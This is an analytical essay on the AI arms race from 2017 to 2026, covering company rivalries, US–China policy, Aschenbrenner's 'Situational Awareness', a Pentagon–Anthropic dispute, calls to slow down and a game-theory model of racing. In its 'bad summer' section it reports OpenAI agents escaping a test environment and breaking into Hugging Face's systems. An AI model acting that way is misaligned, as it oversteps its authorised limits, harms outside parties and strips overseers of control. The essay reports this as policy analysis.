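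In 2017 Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry and his stake of almost $30 billion came out in Musk's lawsuit, according to The Star's *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board in an email, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that releasing a small model soon would make it harder for new competitors to get funding. Musk registered his own AI company in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. The judge in his lawsuit found it "ironic" that he was building the same technology despite the risks he described, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Musk lost the case.

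Seven senior people left OpenAI, partly because they thought it was not careful enough, and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that if powerful AI was coming anyway, companies that cared about safety should be among the leaders. Tallinn led the first round of investment. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in mid-2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released its own chatbot the following March. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) argues that both companies' founding principles have given way to "an arms race for market share".

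Warnings about AI probably brought the AGI race forward by a few years and helped decide which companies would lead it. Someone replying to Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* on a forum in 2023 went further and wrote that the AI safety community had "created the AGI race". That is an overstatement, because the Google researchers who published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 were not responding to warnings about extinction, and Google, Facebook and Baidu all had the money and the commercial reasons to build large models eventually. But OpenAI bet on very large models earlier than they did, and Google hurried because it was frightened by ChatGPT.

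Defenders of the laboratories say it is better for people worried about AI's dangers to lead its development. This helps only if those people behave differently from their competitors when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, as Anthropic did for a few months in 2022. Defenders also say that if nobody had built large models until later, faster chips would have made progress more sudden, but nobody can test this.

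### Governments before 2024

Governments have given several reasons for acting on AI. This table sorts seven official texts and the scientists' 2023 statement by the reasons they give.

| Text | Danger from AI | Danger from a rival | Economic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Main reason |
| US chip export controls, October 2022 | No | Main reason | No |
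| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Only reason | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Main reason | No | Mentioned |
| US-China commission's recommendation, November 2024 | No | Main reason | No |
| Renaming of the British institute, February 2025 | Main reason, mostly misuse | No rival state named | Also prominent |
| Renaming of the American institute, June 2025 | Mentioned | Prominent | Main reason |
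| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mentioned | Main reason | Equally prominent |

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. Two months later China's cabinet published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, about $150 billion. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". As with Sputnik, a demonstration impressed officials more than any warning had. But Chinese officials were already working on AI policy, and the Obama administration had published its own plans in late 2016, so China would probably have produced something similar without AlphaGo. The argument that warnings about AI led to DeepMind, and that DeepMind's work then led to China's plan, is weak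 at each step.

On 7 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. The month before, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Jason Matheny, who worked on technology policy in the White House until that summer, had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Warnings about those risks may therefore have had some influence behind the scenes, but the rivalry with China was reason enough for the controls.

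China retaliated against the American controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which each side's efforts justify the other's. This is a security dilemma, although the fund was China's third in a decade and the first came long before the controls.

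The warnings had much more effect in 2023. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met all three men a few days earlier, and in June he announced a summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test new models.

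Just before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report their safety tests of the most powerful models, using a law from the Korean War. His aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, much as Reagan had after *WarGames*. The summit was entirely about the danger from advanced models and probably would not have happened without the warnings, but it was ChatGPT that made politicians listen. None of these measures limited what a company or a country could build.

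Werner noticed that the leading laboratories had once spoken of benefits and risks for all of humanity but increasingly warned about what would happen if China got ahead. In July 2024 Altman used this argument in the *Washington Post* to call for large investments in infrastructure. Werner thought it was about the only argument that could still win funding from both parties in Washington, but pointed out that Chinese leaders could read it too. If they believed that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, she argued, they would either try harder to catch up or try to stop American development, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. She estimated that China was about a year behind at the time.

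### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him two months earlier from a team that worked on controlling superintelligence. He argued from trends in computing power and algorithms that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A company could then run millions of copies and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. In his view, the first country to do this would have a military advantage that might overcome even nuclear deterrence, so a lead of a few months could be decisive.

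Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal their work. He expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, in what he called "the Project", and he wanted it to. He also saw a danger from AI itself, because people had not yet learned to control systems smarter than themselves. He thought they probably could, but were most likely to fail if they had to hurry. If the United States had a healthy lead, he argued, it could give up some of it to work on safety, but in a close race neither side could risk slowing down.

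He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also realise that falling a few months behind might mean staying behind for ever. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and would suspect the other of doing so, and "breakout" would be "too easy". He contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the late Cold War, when both sides had thousands of warheads and neither could have won by secretly building more. With superintelligence, he thought a small head start might be enough to win. He wanted an agreement eventually, but only once the United States was clearly winning and could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting its rules.

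Gideon Futerman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, replied a month later that the essay presented China rather than the technology as the threat. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger from AGI, while three described a race with China. He used Sears's work to argue that states usually fail to deal with threats to humanity when a national security narrative prevails. He also said the essay was helping to create the world it claimed to predict, because a government that believes its survival depends on winning will race even if nobody is racing against it.

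Futerman doubted that the United States would ever use its lead to improve safety. To get the lead, it would have to persuade itself that supremacy was a matter of survival, and then stop believing this in time to slow down. He also saw a contradiction in what Aschenbrenner wrote about China. If Chinese leaders understood that superintelligence could defeat their nuclear deterrent, they might attack before the Americans finished it. If they did not, there was less need to race them. He also argued that if AGI was so expensive that only a national emergency could pay for it, governments could delay it by not declaring one. This last argument is weaker now, since private companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres by 2025.

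One reader objected that Futerman treated the choice as one between two stories, when Aschenbrenner had made a claim about incentives. If agreements are unstable, the reader argued, a better story will not fix them. Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage on treaties, but thought Aschenbrenner had barely argued for its claim. The reader also pointed out that Aschenbrenner wanted American leadership for the sake of humanity, because he thought free countries would let many different values flourish. Futerman answered that a race would be just as dangerous whatever the motive. Finally, the reader wanted him to compare the risks of racing with those of cooperation, which might spread dangerous technology or entrench authoritarian governments. Futerman replied that even if a treaty would fail, racing would not necessarily be best, because governments could still regulate AI in the ordinary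 way.

Each of them has some historical support. The Soviet germ weapons programme was the kind of cheating Aschenbrenner fears. But the American government did not use its lead to slow down in either the Manhattan Project or the Minuteman build-up.

### From a commission to an action plan

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, began its list of recommendations with "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It offered little evidence that China had such a programme. Nothing public shows that Aschenbrenner's essay prompted the recommendation, and the commission was already hawkish about China. Congress did not set up the programme, but the comparison spread. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February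 2025. In November 2025 Trump compared his Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, to the Manhattan Project.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. A week later Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

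Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 and test it, so the gap between American and Chinese AI was easy to check, unlike the missile gap. R1 proved that a Chinese company was close behind, but not that the Chinese government had a Manhattan Project, since a hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek. Some said that the export controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to work more efficiently, while Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more than ever. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that the controls were slowing him down.

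Three weeks after the release of R1, governments met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. Vice President J. D. Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. But the institute stayed in the civilian science ministry, and its staff continued to study how people might lose control of AI.

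In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. In September it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The center remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency.

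In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and promises both an industrial revolution and a renaissance. It recommends fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also proposes research on how to understand and control AI systems, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so the earlier warnings had not disappeared from policy. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

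### Race talk and regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that companies and politicians use the AI race to get rid of rules they dislike. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. As evidence, he quotes OpenAI's March 2025 advice to the White House, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He also cites a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China.

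Abiri argues that giving up protections to stay ahead makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down a lot and if going faster makes the country safer. He disputes all three. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so he thinks it foolish to give up permanent protections for such a brief advantage. Aschenbrenner could answer that a lead of a few months is enough if it comes at the right time. Abiri is less convincing when he says that environmental standards "created" the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, because both also received a great deal of government money. But he needs only to show that sensible rules don't slow companies down much, and testing a model for a few weeks before release is cheap compared with training it.

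Appeals to the race with China have not always prevented regulation. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In September, California required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Trump tried again to block state AI laws in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court. AI companies would have had reasons to oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry, so the race probably strengthened their argument more than it changed their aim.

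### Existential risk and military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, more directly blame the people who warn about AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), they say that AI companies and safety organisations use the supposed arms race and "speculative" existential risks to justify putting unreliable systems into military use. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate risks and let society decide which were acceptable. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people and a design target a thousand times lower.

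Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and given them looser meanings. A general who hears that a model is safe may then assume that it has met the standards for a weapon or a reactor. Their criticism of the vocabulary is sound, but they portray the Cold War somewhat too favorably, since Starr's limits were for power stations and not for bomb tests.

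Critics have a weaker case against warnings about existential risk, because many people who warn about extinction also oppose military AI. Musk, Hawking and thousands of researchers signed a letter in 2015 calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The case is stronger against people who both warn about extinction and support military AI, such as Amodei. In October 2024 he proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then offer other countries a share of its benefits. That November, Anthropic agreed to supply its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

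Fear of China did more to justify these contracts than fear of extinction, and the companies also wanted the business. The Action Plan published that month tells the Defense Department to adopt AI faster, but it also acknowledges that experts don't understand well how the most advanced systems work, which makes those systems hard to rely on where lives are at stake.

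## The 2026 alarm over AI and the calls to slow down

Seven months after winning its Pentagon contract, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over what the military could do with its AI. By September its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. President Trump replied that the United States had a race to win, but he also signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies and agreed to open a channel with China for communicating about AI accidents. So far the warnings of 2026 have led to modest restraint and much talk of racing, but most of the racing itself began before the warnings.

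### The Pentagon and Claude

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered the armed forces in a memo to become "AI-first". He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He also wanted new contracts to let the military use AI for any lawful purpose.

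Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused any restrictions. At the end of February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a hostile country might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

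Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

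This was an attempt at military capture, and it partly worked. The Pentagon did not take over Anthropic, and the company kept its restrictions. But other companies now know what can happen to them if they refuse, and the judges accepted that a civilian company's control over its own product could be a danger. Hegseth wanted the technology because it was useful, and fear of extinction had little to do with any of this. The dispute also weakens Khlaaf and West's complaint that warnings about existential risk help to put unreliable AI into military use. Anthropic had warned most loudly, and it was the company that refused, although it had already been supplying the military for more than a year.

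### A model held back and a bad summer

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave the model to a few dozen companies and other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Repairs have been slow. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

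Anthropic gave up sales by holding Mythos back. But by announcing the model, it also told every intelligence agency what such a model could do, so the announcement may have been an attention hazard. The effect was probably small, since any agency that followed the field would have worked this out within months.

Over the summer AI systems began to cause the sort of trouble that people had warned about, and, as with Sputnik and AlphaGo, events had more effect than years of argument. In the worst case, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Other companies had milder incidents. Martin, a former Treasury official, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI had in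 effect lost control of its technology, and that this frightened some of the best-informed people in the industry. Martin also mentions a report in which Anthropic described users who had tried to get Claude's help with research that could contribute to biological weapons.

### A week in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he told the BBC there was a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future" unless progress slowed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, gave a similar warning. Both warnings were clear examples of humanity securitization.

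In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons on 12 September for slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

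He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

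Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI behaves. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He correctly expected legal trouble with the second step. The Associated Press reported that six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

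The essay also warned that Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China pulled ahead in AI. Amodei had been combining the two warnings all year. In January, according to Semafor, he wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In May, Anthropic argued in a paper that democracies had to lead in AI and that American export controls were protecting their advantage. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions could.

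Fear of AI and fear of China lead to the same policy only if the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its advantage. Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips so that American companies could slow down and stay ahead. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in 2024.

Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that AI should slow down. This was remarkable for such bitter competitors, but agreeing carried little risk because none of them had to act alone. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell that week. However, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale because of safety concerns.

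### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Trump rejected a slowdown within days. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 26 September he compared fears about AI to climate change and other things he calls hoaxes, and said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Asked about cooperating with China, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

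Amodei and Aschenbrenner thought a lead in AI would allow the United States to slow down, but Trump thought it was a reason not to slow down. Futerman had predicted something like this in his reply to Aschenbrenner.

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI, and Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". The response was probably more to what Amodei had written about China than to what he had written about AI. Chinese leaders did not dismiss the danger of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping said at the White House on 24 September that AI must stay under human control, while Trump resisted any curbs.

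Both governments therefore responded mainly to the rivalry. Trump would have done so even if Amodei had not brought it up. The AI Action Plan had promised global dominance fourteen months earlier, and Trump's supporters already disliked Amodei. The passage on China may have done more harm in Beijing, where it gave officials an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the essay.

Commentators attacked the essay from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instincts were right. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a slight advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh everything else, anyone should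 assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei has no good answer to the second question in the essay, since he wrote it out of fear that people were losing the ability to control AI.

The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. Brookings, a think tank, puts the 2026 spending plans of four large American technology companies at $650 billion, far beyond anything in China. But Anthropic wrote in its May paper that Chinese laboratories' models were "not far behind" in intelligence. On 3 December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American models.

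Brookings also finds that Chinese officials are less interested in a race to AGI than in making AI efficient, getting people to use it and building it into machines. If so, the United States may be partly mistaken about the race it is in. Chinese AI is clearly good, unlike the Soviet missile force of 1961, but the Chinese government may not be trying to win the race to AGI that Washington is afraid of losing.

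### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of technology companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence", his new name for all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

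David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Vice President J. D. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The companies kept competing in the meantime. On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced products designed to make AI more capable and independent. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings from their staff months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

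The Accord has since become more specific. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. Outside auditors would be a real change if they get enough access and can publish what they find. But these commitments don't limit how powerful an AI system a company may build or how quickly.

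### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials were already planning to discuss AI safety before the September warnings. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks when they met in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). It quotes former American officials who thought the talks would also help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. On 7 September, five days before Amodei's essay, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI.

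Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. They proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Civilian economic officials were running the talks, so the military had not taken over, at least on this subject.

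The leaders' summit in Washington that week ended without a formal agreement on AI, and Trump said that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about it". Two days later, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and another round of AI talks in November. They also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But at the start of October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi* (2026) reported that Trump still refused to cooperate.

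These positions conflict less than they seem to. Trump said he did not want to "integrate" American and Chinese work on AI, and a hotline does not require that. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles. A hotline for AI incidents can stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, but it does not slow the development of such systems.

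Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump opposing global rules that might hold AI back and Xi asking for coordination on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though the phrase is very vague.

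Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is close to one of the assurances the Pentagon had punished Anthropic over nine months earlier. But Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations, and the narrower wording would leave each country free to decide what counts as major. Neither country can easily check whether a person or a program ordered the other's drone to fire.

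Meanwhile, the competition over chips continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

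### Six weeks and a compact

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

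The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. That benefit is tiny, as expected from one company acting alone. The delay matters more as a test of whether competitors will do the same. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

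On the same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee asked for a British law on AI in September, but Burnham wants international principles to come first. As at Bletchley in 2023, Britain is presenting AI itself as the main danger and trying to get the United States and China to agree.

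### Words and deeds

| Response in 2026 | Type | Words | Deeds by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Military capture | Anthropic is a security risk | One court rejected a designation, another upheld one |
| Anthropic and Mythos | Restraint by a company | Too dangerous for general release | Access for selected organisations only |
| Trump's replies to the slowdown call | Racing | "Whoever wins AI, wins" | Tighter chip controls |
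| White House Accord | Restraint | "Morally binding" controls | Safety teams and auditors due by 31 December |
| US–China talks | Restraint | Humans to take part in military decisions | Plans for an incident channel |
| Anthropic's slowdown | Restraint by a company | Pace the frontier | Six-week delay to one model |
| Manchester Compact | Restraint | Humans must always keep control | A Cabinet committee and plans for 2027 |

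Trump's words were much more alarming than anything his government did in response to the September warnings. No government is publicly known to have started a crash programme because of the warnings, and the chip controls are a way to slow China down rather than to speed up American development. But Roosevelt did not approve a full programme to build the atomic bomb until more than two years after Einstein signed his letter, so the lack of a similar AI programme after three months is weak evidence that the warnings won't lead to one.

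Secrecy is harder to judge, because a government might not announce that it had classified AI research. The public evidence is mixed. Outside evaluators were gaining access to Anthropic, and the Accord encouraged other companies to admit them too, but Trump, in his remark about not opening up, argued for sharing less with foreigners.

### What governments would have done anyway

The United States would almost certainly have kept racing without the alarm. Its chip controls dated from 2022 and the Action Plan from 2025. Technology companies' spending plans for 2026 and Hegseth's fight with Anthropic also came before Coxon resigned. The incident channel would probably exist too, since the two governments had agreed in May to talk about AI safety. Even the promise about military decisions had a precedent in Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control the use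 of nuclear weapons.

The Accord is the most likely example of the alarm changing something in Washington. Basu presents it as the government's response to the summer's safety failures, and Trump had shown no interest in such an agreement before them. The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of the warnings. Trump could have ignored Amodei, as he had ignored others, if the incidents had not happened. Officials could also have treated the incidents as ordinary hacking if people like Amodei and Coxon had not said what they might lead to.

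China's position hardly changed. Li Qiang had proposed an international organisation for AI in July 2025, and Xi's calls for human control fit that policy. The policy also lets China look more responsible than the United States without hurting its own companies. Even if Amodei had written nothing, Beijing would probably have said the same things in the autumn of 2026, except for the accusation of fearmongering.

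The September alarm probably made Burnham's proposal more ambitious, since the warning about AI improving itself closely matches Amodei's first reason for slowing down. But Burnham would have needed some theme for Britain's G20 presidency anyway, and AI was an obvious choice for the country that had held the Bletchley summit. Whether the proposal leads to any restraint depends on Trump, who told Xi eleven days before Burnham's announcement that he opposed global rules.

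## Why the same warning can slow a race or speed it up: a worked model

Amodei's September essay warned about both AI and China. A government has reason to hold back if it fears a technology and to hurry if it fears a rival. A simple game helps explain when each reason outweighs the other, and how a government can fully believe a warning and still race.

### Two states, two choices

Suppose two equally capable states each decide whether to race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 4. If either races, the winner gains V and the other state loses L. Racing can also cause a disaster in which each state loses D, even if it held back. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if one state races and 20 per cent if both do, and nobody wins if a disaster happens. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

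To keep the arithmetic simple, let V equal L. A state that races alone can expect 0.9V − 0.1D, and a state that restrains alone can expect −0.9L − 0.1D. If both race, each is as likely to win as to lose, so the gains and losses cancel and leave −0.2D.

| What both states believe | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = L = 10, D = 20 | 7 | 4 | −4 | −11 |
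| V = L = 10, D = 60 | 3 | 4 | −12 | −15 |
| V = L = 20, D = 60 | 12 | 4 | −12 | −24 |

In the first row, racing is best whatever the rival does. It brings 7 instead of 4 if the rival restrains, and −4 instead of −11 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −4, although both would have got 4 if they had both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, notes that people who say nobody can stop the AI race usually have something like this in mind.

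Now suppose scientists persuade both governments that a disaster would be three times as bad as they thought, so D rises to 60. Racing against a rival that restrains now brings only 3, so restraint is better. But if the rival races, racing is still better, because staying out lowers the chance of disaster but makes defeat almost certain. Each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

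A state then loses 1 point if it races when its rival would have held back, and 3 points if it holds back when its rival races. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than three times as likely to hold back as to race, which means the chance that the rival races is below 25 per cent.

In the third row, the warning has also convinced both governments that the technology is twice as powerful as they thought, which doubles V and L to 20. Racing is again each government's best choice, whatever its rival does. The governments fear the disaster just as much as in the second row, but they now have more to gain by winning and more to lose by coming second.

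### How frightening a warning has to be

With V and L at 10, racing is best whatever the rival does if D is below 50, and restraint is best whatever the rival does if D is above 90. Between those values, the best choice depends on how likely the rival is to race. A warning that raises D from 20 to 45 therefore doesn't change the best choice, even if everyone believes it. Raising D from 60 to 80 makes a big difference, because at 80 a state should restrain unless it thinks the rival is more than 75 per cent likely to race.

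When V (the prize) and L (the cost of losing) both double to 20, the range of danger in which a state's choice depends on its rival's rises to 140–180. Each extra point on both V and L offsets nine points of extra danger, because a state that races alone has a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster. To slow a race, a warning that describes how powerful a technology is must therefore frighten governments far more than it impresses them.

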